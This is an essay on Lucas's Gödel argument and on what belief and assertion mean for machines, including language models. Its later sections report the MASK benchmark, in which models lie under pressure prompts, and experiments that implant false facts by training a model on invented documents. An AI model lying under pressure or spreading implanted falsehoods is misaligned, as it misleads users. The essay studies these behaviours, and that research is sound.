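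Much of the trust people have in their beliefs may consist of acting on them, rather than of a further belief that they are true. Löb's theorem doesn't restrict this kind of trust. A woman who believes that it is raining takes her umbrella without first having to believe that if she believes it is raining, then it is. In the same way, the arithmetical swan machine could act on "Cygnus is white" and open the gate of the white birds' pond without any belief about whether its theorems are true.

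A mathematician who lists some axioms and says that everything she could prove from them is true probably comes as close as anyone does to the forbidden attitude. She may well be right, and she may have excellent reasons. But if the axioms are consistent and include arithmetic, her statement doesn't follow from them. She can add it to the list, but she will presumably trust the longer list for the same reasons, and her statement of that trust won't be on the list either.

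## Whether Gödel's theorem shows that people are not theorem provers

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, J. R. Lucas (1961) used Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to argue that people differ from every machine, because a mathematician who trusts her axioms can accept a sentence that she can't derive from them. Any formal system with enough arithmetic has a sentence G, its *Gödel sentence*, that it can prove equivalent to "this system doesn't prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which amounts to proving not-G. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

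Lucas's argument runs as follows.

1. A machine has a definite number of initial assumptions and types of operation. We can write these down as axioms and rules, so each machine corresponds to a formal system.
2. The sentences that the machine can "produce as being true" are the theorems of that system. (This is the identification on which the rest depends.)
3. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it can't prove its Gödel sentence G.
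4. So the machine can't produce G as true. (From 2 and 3.)
5. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
6. So the person can do something that the machine can't, and isn't that machine. (From 4 and 5.)
7. The same reasoning applies to any other consistent machine that can do arithmetic, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Step 2 combines the assertion and derivation definitions, because it treats everything in the machine's output as both held true and derived.

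The argument works for the arithmetical swan machine through step 6. We already know that this machine is consistent, so we know that its Gödel sentence is true and that the machine will never print it. Lucas needs step 7 because nobody had suggested that we are the arithmetical swan machine.

Giving the machine G as a new axiom makes it a different machine, with a Gödel sentence of its own. A programmer could have the machine add Gödel sentences endlessly, but the rule for adding them is then part of the machine, and Gödel's method applies to the machine with that rule. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist (someone who holds that minds are machines) has to move first by naming a definite machine. Alan Turing had objected that nobody could triumph over all machines at once. Lucas doesn't need to, since he claims only that he differs from each machine in at least one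 respect, however trivial.

### Why Lucas lets machines assert things

Many people would reject step 2 because they think a machine can print a sentence without holding anything true. Lucas could have used this objection to argue that minds are not machines without relying on Gödel's theorem. In *Satan stultified* (2003), a reply to Benacerraf first published in 1968, he refuses to impose this "definitional stop" because it "will cut no ice with a mechanist". If only minds can produce something as true *by definition*, machines cannot do so whatever Gödel proved, but the mechanist can reject the definition.

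Lucas tries to refute mechanists from their own premise that everything a person says results from wiring and input. Given that premise, they have to regard "producing something as true", in people as in machines, as a process that follows fixed rules from fixed starting points. Lucas concludes that whatever a machine produces as true must be a theorem of some formal system, though not necessarily of the system in which its programmers told it to write proofs.

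Gaifman (2000), in *What Godel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, points out that Gödel sentences belong to deductive systems and theorem provers, and that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) is in general neither. A chess program has no Gödel sentence until somebody decides which of its outputs are assertions about arithmetic. Dennett similarly complained that people don't sit around uttering theorems, but joke, nod and make slips of the tongue. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect he read to a conference in 1990, replies that a machine representing a graduate would at least have to pass school mathematics. He seems right that some of its output would therefore have to be what we could take for assertions about numbers.

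A harder problem is that a machine's workings and its assertions may correspond to different formal systems. Suppose a program simulates every cell in a woman's brain. Its rules form a system with theorems such as "this neuron fires at noon" and, eventually, "she says G", which is a different theorem from G itself. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* makes this point about whatever physical process leads people to see that a Gödel sentence is true. We might be able to model that process as operations on a formal system, but the operations needn't resemble a proof of the sentence.

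Lucas could answer by building another system from what she says. If she is a machine, some program lists every sentence of arithmetic that she would ever assert, and we can take those sentences as axioms. If they are consistent and include enough arithmetic, the new system has a Gödel sentence that she never asserts. This lets us identify her with a formal system, but in the same way that we made a random printer rational by listing its output as its axioms. We learn nothing from the new system about how she reasons, and we have no particular reason to think it is consistent.

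### What Lucas can prove and Maud can't

Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, calls the machine Maud and argues that Gödel's theorem stops her from deriving G from her axioms by her rules. Lucas can't do that either, because nobody can. He can give an *informal* argument for G, but the theorem doesn't stop Maud from giving one too. She can prove "if I am consistent, then G", and she might convince herself of G, as long as she doesn't count being convinced as having a proof. Benacerraf therefore accuses Lucas of using "prove" in one sense for the machine and another for himself.

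Benacerraf looks for a single sense of "prove" that would make the argument work. Lucas might mean that he can derive G in some stronger formal system, such as Maud's own with G added as an axiom, but Maud can also prove that G is a theorem of that system. Lucas would have to add that he can prove the stronger system's axioms, in some absolute sense of "prove" that no single formal system captures. Benacerraf allows that there may be such a sense, but sees very little reason to think that Lucas can prove, in that sense, what each machine can't.

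Lucas replies that he never claimed to prove G in an absolute sense. Logicians use "provable" for what follows in a given system, and he had contrasted this with what he could produce as true. He also thinks Benacerraf has forgotten that Maud is a machine. Anything she does to convince herself is a result of her program, so her convictions are also the output of some formal system.

This answer is incomplete. Suppose we give the arithmetical swan machine a second printer, for sentences it is convinced of without a proof, and it prints G there. The two printouts together still correspond to one system, and if that system is consistent, its Gödel sentence appears on neither. So Lucas is right that Gödel's theorem still applies to Maud when we include convictions. But we knew that the first printout was consistent because its axioms are true in some world and its rules are valid. We have no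 such assurance about a list of convictions, so we can't tell whether the new Gödel sentence is true. Lucas would need to know that a machine as complicated as himself is consistent.

### Knowing only the conditional

Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true. The system can prove this conditional too, so it gives the person no advantage over the machine. To assert G itself, the person must know that the system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before the 1961 paper appeared, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. Salmon (2001), in *The Limits of Human Mathematics*, grants that we may know that some simple systems are consistent. It is far from obvious that we could know this about a system complex enough to capture everything people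 can prove.

According to Putnam, the mistake is to infer from "I can see that if the system is consistent, G is true" that "if the system is consistent, I can see that G is true". A woman with a sealed envelope can see that if it contains the winning ticket, she is rich, but it doesn't follow that if the ticket is inside, she can see that she is rich. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* (Rucker, 2020) gives the example of sharing a house with someone for fifteen years and growing confident that they are consistent, until one day they begin to say things that are completely insane.

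The mechanist claims that a certain machine is equivalent to Lucas. Lucas replies, in effect, that this claim already vouches for the machine's consistency, since an inconsistent machine couldn't be equivalent to him. He also proposes asking the mechanist whether the machine can prove its Gödel sentence, G. If it can, it is inconsistent and so not equivalent to Lucas. If it can't, there is at least one sentence that it doesn't prove, so it is consistent, and Lucas can assert G. Lucas says that a mechanist who doesn't know the answer should go and work it out.

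This is clever, but it gives Lucas information that the machine didn't get. If we give the machine the same information, by adding the axiom that its old system is consistent, it proves the old G. Lucas would say it is now a different machine. But if he is a machine, the information changed him too, and the mechanist was describing Lucas as he was before he heard it. And if the mechanist is only guessing that the system is consistent, Lucas's confidence in G can be no better than the guess.

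Benacerraf's own conclusion is more modest. He shows that three claims about a machine can't all be true: that it can prove everything Lucas can, that Lucas can prove it includes basic arithmetic, and that Lucas can prove that he can prove everything it does. Lucas would give up the claim that the machine can match him. But we could give up one of the others, and then he may be a machine that can't find out which machine it is. (Benacerraf warns that even this result is shaky, because a sentence equivalent to "I can't prove this sentence" seems to produce a contradiction from his assumptions about proof alone.)

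Lucas objects that this kind of mechanism is empty, because it doesn't specify a machine. He also thinks it is incoherent, because it would make him *some* machine even though he can show, for each particular machine, that he isn't that one. The first objection has some force, but the second fails. Carlson's truthful machine knows that it is some machine, but it can't know that it isn't running its actual program, because that is false.

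In a 1951 lecture that Salmon quotes and defends, Gödel cautiously concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve, or both. He allowed that a finite rule might produce every axiom that people find evident. In that case, we could recognise each axiom as true, but we could never know with mathematical certainty that the rule produces only truths. At best, we could be confident of this in the way we are confident of a well-tested generalisation. Krajewski (2020), another critic of Lucas, accepts that Gödel's theorems imply we can't prove that we are consistent.

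### People as inconsistent machines

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its Gödel sentence, so Lucas could not cite that sentence as something the machine cannot prove. Lucas admits that people contradict themselves, but he compares this to a machine's occasional malfunctions. If we were inconsistent systems, he argues, we would say anything and would be content to affirm both halves of a contradiction. In fact people are selective about what they assert, and they try to remove contradictions when they notice them.

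Being selective about what one asserts doesn't show that one's assumptions are consistent. The swan machine prints only "Cygnus is white", although its axioms are contradictory and everything follows from them. Similarly, Parikh's man with contradictory beliefs about Gandhi and Hitler still won't agree that pigs fly. A mechanist can therefore say that people are machines with some contradictory assumptions that are selective about which conclusions they draw. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways this could work. The machine might use a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything, or the contradiction might lie so deep that the machine never uses it.

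Selectivity is a much bigger problem for the derivation definition. By that definition, the man would be as rational in asserting that pigs fly as in asserting that Hitler was a man, since both follow from his premises. Lucas is surely right that we would think the man had lost his mind if he said that pigs fly. His refusal to say so is evidence that people aren't machines that derive whatever they can from fixed axioms, but they could still be machines of another kind.

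One of the machines Lucas considers has a rule that whenever it has proved both p and not-p, it rejects whichever has the longer proof. He calls this special pleading, because the machine would accept modus ponens on one occasion and reject it on another merely to avoid a contradiction. That is a good criticism of the rule. Lucas says that people who find that an axiom leads to a contradiction reject it altogether. But a swan machine that revises its axioms by the AGM method does this too, since it never uses a dropped axiom in a later proof.

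To apply Gödel's theorem to a self-correcting machine, we first have to decide which of its sentences count as theorems. Lucas thinks the theorem would still apply because the machine would correct itself by definite rules, but he skips this step. Suppose the revising swan machine also knows arithmetic, and prints "Cygnus is white" on Monday and "Cygnus is not white" on Tuesday. We have to decide whether to count both sentences as theorems, only one, or neither.

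- If we count everything it ever prints, its system is inconsistent, although it didn't contradict itself on either day.
- If we count only what it accepts on Tuesday, its system is consistent and has a Gödel sentence, but the machine might accept that sentence on Wednesday.
- If we count what it accepts at some point and never gives up, there may be no program that lists those sentences, since it would have to anticipate every future revision. Gödel's theorem in its usual form then doesn't apply.

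Step 2 assumes that each machine has one formal system, but this machine has no obvious one. Lucas makes nearly the same point about people when he describes a rational agent's output as "a series of formal systems", with some principle of non-contradiction leading from one to the next. He adds that nobody can formalise this principle. He may be right about the principle people use, but the machine shows that revising beliefs doesn't in itself require an unformalisable one.

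In his retrospect, Lucas concedes that his argument does not work against mechanists who think our inconsistency is too deep to show up in a lifetime. He replies that they would have to accept that all argument is irrational, including their own. But naive set theory, which he mentions himself, turned out to be inconsistent, and the mathematicians who had used it were not irrational. They repaired the theory and kept most of what they had done with it.

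### Whiteley's sentence

C. H. Whiteley thought that the truth of mechanism shouldn't depend on what looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". In his reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), he applied the same trick to Lucas with the sentence (W) "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". W causes trouble for Lucas because he thinks a mind can properly assert its own consistency.

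1. Suppose that Lucas asserts W.
2. He also asserts that he is consistent, and he knows what he has just said.
3. So, by his own account, he has consistently asserted W.
4. But W means that he can't do that, so he has contradicted himself.

Lucas therefore can't consistently assert W, which makes W true, but anyone else can. This doesn't show that Lucas's mind differs in kind from Whiteley's, so it is hard to see why a truth that we can assert and a machine can't should show that we aren't machines. Lucas could reply that G is a precise statement about numbers, whereas W depends on the loose phrase "consistently assert". That difference is real, and W doesn't prove that we are machines, but it does show that a speaker may be unable to assert a truth just because it is about that speaker.

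W also separates assertion from belief. Lucas can follow the four lines and silently believe W without contradicting himself, because W concerns only what he asserts. "I am not saying anything" is a simpler example, since people can believe it truly whenever they are silent but can never say it truly. John Williams's *Moore's Paradoxes and Iterated Belief* (2007) likewise explains the absurdity of *believing* "p and I don't believe that p" before the absurdity of asserting it. (He is not the Bernard Williams who wrote about B-states.) Under the assertion definition, a machine can't believe something without asserting it.

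To close off this escape, we have to change the sentence to "Lucas cannot consistently believe this sentence". If he believes it, notices that he does, and thinks he is consistent, he contradicts himself even if he says nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Douglas Hofstadter's claim that we wouldn't even believe Whiteley's original sentence. That seems wrong, though it seems plausible for the new version. Lucas could still follow an argument that the new sentence is true, and it is unclear how he could do so without coming to believe it. Cases like this made Schwarz doubt our ordinary reasoning about our own attitudes.

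### Accepting a system and deriving sentences in it

These objections are all compatible with people sometimes accepting a Gödel sentence. Many mathematicians would assert the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic, though they don't derive it from Peano's axioms. In the 1951 lecture, Gödel explains that anyone who perceives that some axioms are correct also perceives, with the same certainty, that they are consistent, which can't be derived from those axioms.

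Suppose that two students, Nina and Tom, write out the same proofs from Peano's axioms. Nina *accepts* the system, because she thinks the axioms are true of the whole numbers. Tom only derives sentences in it as an exercise. He has no opinion about the axioms and would work just as carefully from "every swan is white". If their teacher asks whether the axioms could ever lead to 0 = 1, Nina has a reason to say no, and once she has studied Gödel's proof, she also has a reason to assert the Gödel sentence G. Tom has no reason to do either.

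Giving Tom more axioms doesn't turn him into Nina. If the teacher adds "these axioms are consistent" to his list, he can derive G as part of the exercise, but he still has no opinion about whether G is true. Lucas recalls Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise, in which the Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but insists on having each rule of inference written down as a further premise. Even if the swan machine had the extra axiom "if every swan is white and Cygnus is a swan, then Cygnus is white", it couldn't reach "Cygnus is white" without applying a rule. At some point a reasoner has to use a rule instead of adding it to the premises.

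Lucas takes this readiness to go beyond any given formalisation as a sign that minds aren't machines. But nothing in the story rules out that Nina is a machine. A machine could accept arithmetic in much the same way if it treated the axioms as claims about numbers, concluded for that reason that they were consistent, and withdrew one if they led to a contradiction. Nina's behaviour is instead a problem for the two definitions. The derivation definition counts her and Tom as equally rational, because every line they have written follows from the axioms. The assertion definition gives them exactly the same beliefs until the teacher asks her question.

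## What language models show about assertion and belief

A language model takes some text and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

Nobody gives a language model axioms or rules of inference, yet it produces what look like assertions on any subject. The assertion definition ought to apply to it, but two of the three readings of "asserts" fail. If a model believes whatever it *has printed*, its beliefs include the lines it wrote for villains in people's stories. If it believes whatever it *will eventually print*, it believes every sentence and its negation, because enough runs will produce any sentence as long as the program picks tokens at random and no token has a probability of exactly zero. The remaining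 reading is that a model believes what it would say *if asked*, and its answer can depend on how we ask.

*A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) recounts a talk on how to infer language models' values from their decisions and "reported beliefs". An audience member objected to the word "beliefs", and the speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, since the beliefs researchers elicit from people depend on how they ask. That is a fair reply to anyone who holds models to a stricter standard than people. But when a person gives different answers to different questioners, we usually suppose that one of the answers is what she really thinks, and it is less obvious that we can suppose this about a model.

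### Answers under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compared what models say under pressure with what they say when asked neutrally. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The test works like this:

1. A *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement.
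2. The researchers ask about the same proposition three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions.
3. If the unpressured answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Otherwise the model has no belief on the matter.
4. Another language model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares them. If the pressured answer contradicts the belief, the model has lied. Evasive answers don't count as lies.

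The researchers tested 30 models. Among ten well-known ones, the share of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (a correlation of −0.60).

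The plain assertion definition fits these results badly because it counts both the model's neutral answer and its pressured one as beliefs. Ren and colleagues in effect repair it by counting only the neutral answer. Their rule resembles Kripke's disquotational principle with "not under pressure" in place of "sincerely". It avoids the circularity of defining belief by sincere assent, since we can usually recognise pressure without first knowing what the model believes. But the test can't detect a falsehood that a model tells everyone. If developers trained a model to say in every conversation that Cygnus is black, its neutral answers would all agree, so the rule would count them as its belief whatever went on inside it.

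Williams denied beliefs to his airport machine because its printout could differ from its internal state only if something broke. A model that gives the right poverty rate when asked plainly and a wrong one in a press statement isn't broken. But the swan machine that misinforms visitors in red hats isn't broken either. It would count as a liar under MASK if we treated the hat as pressure, although the machine has nothing to gain. Williams would want to know whether the model had decided to mislead.

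MASK doesn't establish that. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends others to accept, but they build the intent into their scenarios and don't check for it in the model. Some of the scenarios are doubtful cases. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the six kinds of pressure prompt. In one, the model is asked to continue a partial draft that already contains falsehoods. A ghostwriter who did this for a client might be behaving badly, but it isn't clear that she would be asserting anything herself.

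Two further experiments by Ren and colleagues bear on intent. In the first, they followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question designed to remove the pressure, and its reports on whether it had lied agreed with the test in 83.6 per cent of cases, excluding evasions. This is weaker evidence than a confession, because a model that has the poverty rate right can recognise a wrong figure in an earlier answer, whoever wrote it. In the second, they had models choose between many possible outcomes and estimated from the choices how much each model valued honest acts over dishonest ones. Models that valued honesty more lied less. This is closer to what Williams would need because it connects lying with something like aims, though the evidence for those aims is again the models' own output.

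On another view, a model neither lies nor tells the truth. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* describes text predictors as bullshitting, which philosophers use to mean producing speech without regard to truth. This description fits some of the answers given under pressure better than it fits the neutral ones. Highly capable models tended to get more than 70 per cent of the neutral answers right, so something in these models must track the facts.

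### Facts implanted by training

Action-based accounts require a believer to use what it believes as well as repeat it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible news items, others were technical errors that only an expert would notice, and a few were absurd, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square).

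They implanted the facts in three ways. The first was to state the fact in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The second was to edit the internal numbers that seemed to store the original fact. The third was to train the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

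One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. To test how widely the model applied this claim, the researchers asked it for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. They then challenged the model by telling it that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asking it to find the errors in a text that stated the claim, and having a second model argue against it for four turns.

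Training on documents worked best. Except for the absurd facts, the model mostly applied what it had learned to related tasks and stood by it when challenged. The model also used a fact from the system prompt in code and estimates, but often abandoned it when challenged. Direct editing worked poorly throughout.

By McCarthy's or Dennett's standards, the model that writes 450 °F into the oven's code has a good claim to believe that cakes should be baked at that temperature. Supposing that it does lets us predict a wide range of its outputs, and if somebody runs the code, the cakes will burn. But the system prompt is a reason not to treat the model's use of the figure as enough to establish belief. A baker who follows her employer's odd recipe also sets the oven to 450 °F, and we learn what she thinks by asking her whether the recipe is right.

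Slocum and colleagues infer that prompting never changed the model's underlying belief, because the model gave up the prompted facts when challenged. This is probably right, but giving up a claim under challenge doesn't always show that one never believed it. The visitor believed "every swan is white" until she saw a black swan, and then gave it up immediately. The document-trained models often argued back when the second model pointed out real contradictions. In another model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning before answering had almost no effect on the implanted facts. These results are evidence that the facts were deeply entrenched, but a good reasoner would have been easier to persuade.

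The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Nobody was pressing it to lie either time, so the rule of counting only neutral answers doesn't settle which one to count. Parikh would say that the model's use of the law conflicts with the sentences it accepts, as with the woman who says it is raining but leaves her umbrella at home. Cherniak's separate files would also describe the case. Either description is more informative than a yes or no answer to whether the model believes the law.

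Slocum and colleagues compare implanted facts with facts the model learned from ordinary text, which they call genuine knowledge. If an implanted fact passed every test, we would know that it works like genuine knowledge in the model, but not that either is a belief. MASK similarly defines the neutral answer as a belief from the start. These experiments can therefore show which of a model's states behave most like beliefs, but not whether behaving like a belief is enough to be one, because Williams and Dennett would disagree about that even if they agreed about every result.

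### Reading beliefs from internal activity

Evidence from inside a model may also fail to distinguish belief from insincere assertion. Researchers often look for such evidence with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model, with weights chosen to make the sum high for true statements and low for false ones. Slocum and colleagues fitted such probes to 200 general-knowledge questions and applied them to the implanted facts. The probes mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the original facts as false, whether the falsehoods came from the system prompt or from training. The exceptions were the most absurd falsehoods. Since the model often abandoned the prompted facts when challenged, the probe may have detected what was true *according to the prompt*, which a model could track without believing it, as an actor keeps track of what is true in a play.

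Slocum and colleagues then tried a harder test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in it, added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing, and looked for a single weighted sum, or probe, that would separate truths from falsehoods across all 60. They tested the probe on each topic after fitting it to the other 59. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but none of those about events after the model's original training data ended. They warn that even where the probe succeeded, a difference in representation needn't mean disbelief. Their invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on that difference.

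Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like:

- *Accuracy.* The state is mostly right about subjects on which the model is well informed.
- *Coherence.* It doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true, and it respects other logical connections.
- *Uniformity.* It works in the same way across different subjects.
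- *Use.* The model's output depends on it.

They argue that any one of these is a poor guide by itself. For example, a number that recorded how often people write a sentence might be fairly accurate about capital cities, but it would measure the sentence's popularity. The conditions concern what a state does, so they avoid Alexander's objection to defining knowledge as the contents of "Memory Bank 35". But the conditions wouldn't satisfy Williams, because his airport machine could meet all four.

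Here coherence is a condition for having beliefs at all, but with people we treat it as a norm. We say that someone who contradicts himself has beliefs but ought to change them. In *Are language models rational?* (2024), Thomas Hofweber and colleagues ask whether this norm applies to models. Models learn from internet text, which is full of contradictions, so it is unclear why their output should be consistent. But people also learn from contradictory sources, and we still expect them to sort the contradictions out. Ren and colleagues found that larger models' answers pass consistency checks more often, so models seem to do some of this sorting, though this doesn't settle whether the norm applies to them.

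Degrees of belief are also hard to measure in a language model, because the model assigns probabilities to tokens, not propositions. After "Cygnus is", a model might give "white" a probability of only 10 per cent because there are many other ways to continue, such as "swimming" or "a". That wouldn't mean the model is 90 per cent sure that Cygnus is some other colour. We could instead ask the model whether Cygnus is white and look at the probability of "yes". Hofweber and colleagues also try to recover degrees of belief from token probabilities, and conclude that coherence norms apply to some language models but not to others. However, if pressure can change a model's answer from "yes" to "no", it can also change the probability of "yes", so that probability is no more reliable a guide to belief than the answer itself.

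### Whether a model can assert

A language model asserts things in the sense that the assertion definition requires, but it may not perform the speech act that people perform. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI Assertion* that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are. They argue that it must also be open to sanction by those it deals with, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. A model trained only to predict text fails the first condition, since its outputs don't have that function. Further training for correctness may give them that function, but the model still fails the second condition because nobody can sanction it.

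A clerk who keeps giving out the wrong departure times loses the travellers' trust and perhaps his job. It is far from clear that a language model is penalised when users abandon it or developers retrain it, though a defender of machine assertion could compare these to the clerk's losses. The model may have nothing to lose. We met a similar difficulty with Williams's condition, where we couldn't tell whether the model had anything to gain.

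Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertion, in which a person asserts something through a model's output. Mallory (2023) instead treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, from which we can still learn about the world, much as we learn from a thermometer without supposing that it asserts anything. On either view, we can't use Kripke's principle to infer a model's beliefs from what it says, as we can with people. This affects action-based accounts less, because the oven's code is evidence of belief whether or not writing it was an assertion.

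### Prose claims and checked proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had broken the argument in one manuscript and that two others depended on it. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. This looks like proxy assertion, because OpenAI, not the model, answered for the mistake. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the company called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that the results without checked proofs might contain errors. So it is debatable whether anyone had fully asserted the three results.

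A prose proof is meant to convince readers that a derivation exists. It leaves out steps, and confident wording doesn't show that anyone could fill them in. In early 2026, a group of mathematicians gave models a set of ten unpublished research problems called First Proof. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the models confidently produced proofs for all ten, two of which were correct. Models have become far better at mathematics since then, but their fluent proofs can still contain sign errors.

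An invalid step can't pass in a proof written in Lean, a programming language whose small central program, the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, estimates that about 45 per cent of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code. The three withdrawn papers came with none.

Liehr, Munoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate doesn't guarantee that a statement means what you think it means. Xena's example is the sentence "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". This looks like Fermat's last theorem, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the sentence is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, but a similar mistake could turn a hard theorem into an easy one.

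Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. The prose and the code can also contain different arguments. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the checked proof for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, isn't the proof in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two proofs. Readers still have to check the proof in the paper, because Lean checked only the one in the code.

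The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* guidelines also require a proof to use only Lean's standard axioms. The derivation definition alone would let a model "prove" any sentence by adding it as an axiom.

Only the checked proof meets that definition. A correct prose proof gives us good reason to think that a derivation exists, but it isn't one. The definition covers everything a machine asserts, so the model that wrote the manuscripts doesn't meet it, even where its code passes. The broken argument is enough to disqualify the model, just as a single sign error would disqualify any mathematician.

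In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof takes up about 17 million lines of Lean (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*), so nobody can read it all. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists the reasons for accepting it anyway. The proof uses the statement of the hypothesis already in Lean's main library, relies only on the three standard axioms, and has passed every version of the kernel. None of these reasons depends on how Claude found the proof or whether it believes the result.

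Suppose we connect a language model to Lean and let the pair print only sentences whose proofs the kernel accepts. Under the two definitions, the pair is a rational believer, even if the model finds its proofs by guessing. Gödel's theorem implies that if Lean's axioms are consistent, the pair will never print the sentence that expresses their consistency. The model by itself can write in English that the axioms are consistent and give the reasons a mathematician would give. Lucas took people's readiness to go beyond any formal system as a sign that they aren't machines, but the model does this too. It can do so because nothing checks its prose, which is also why it was able to publish a sign error.
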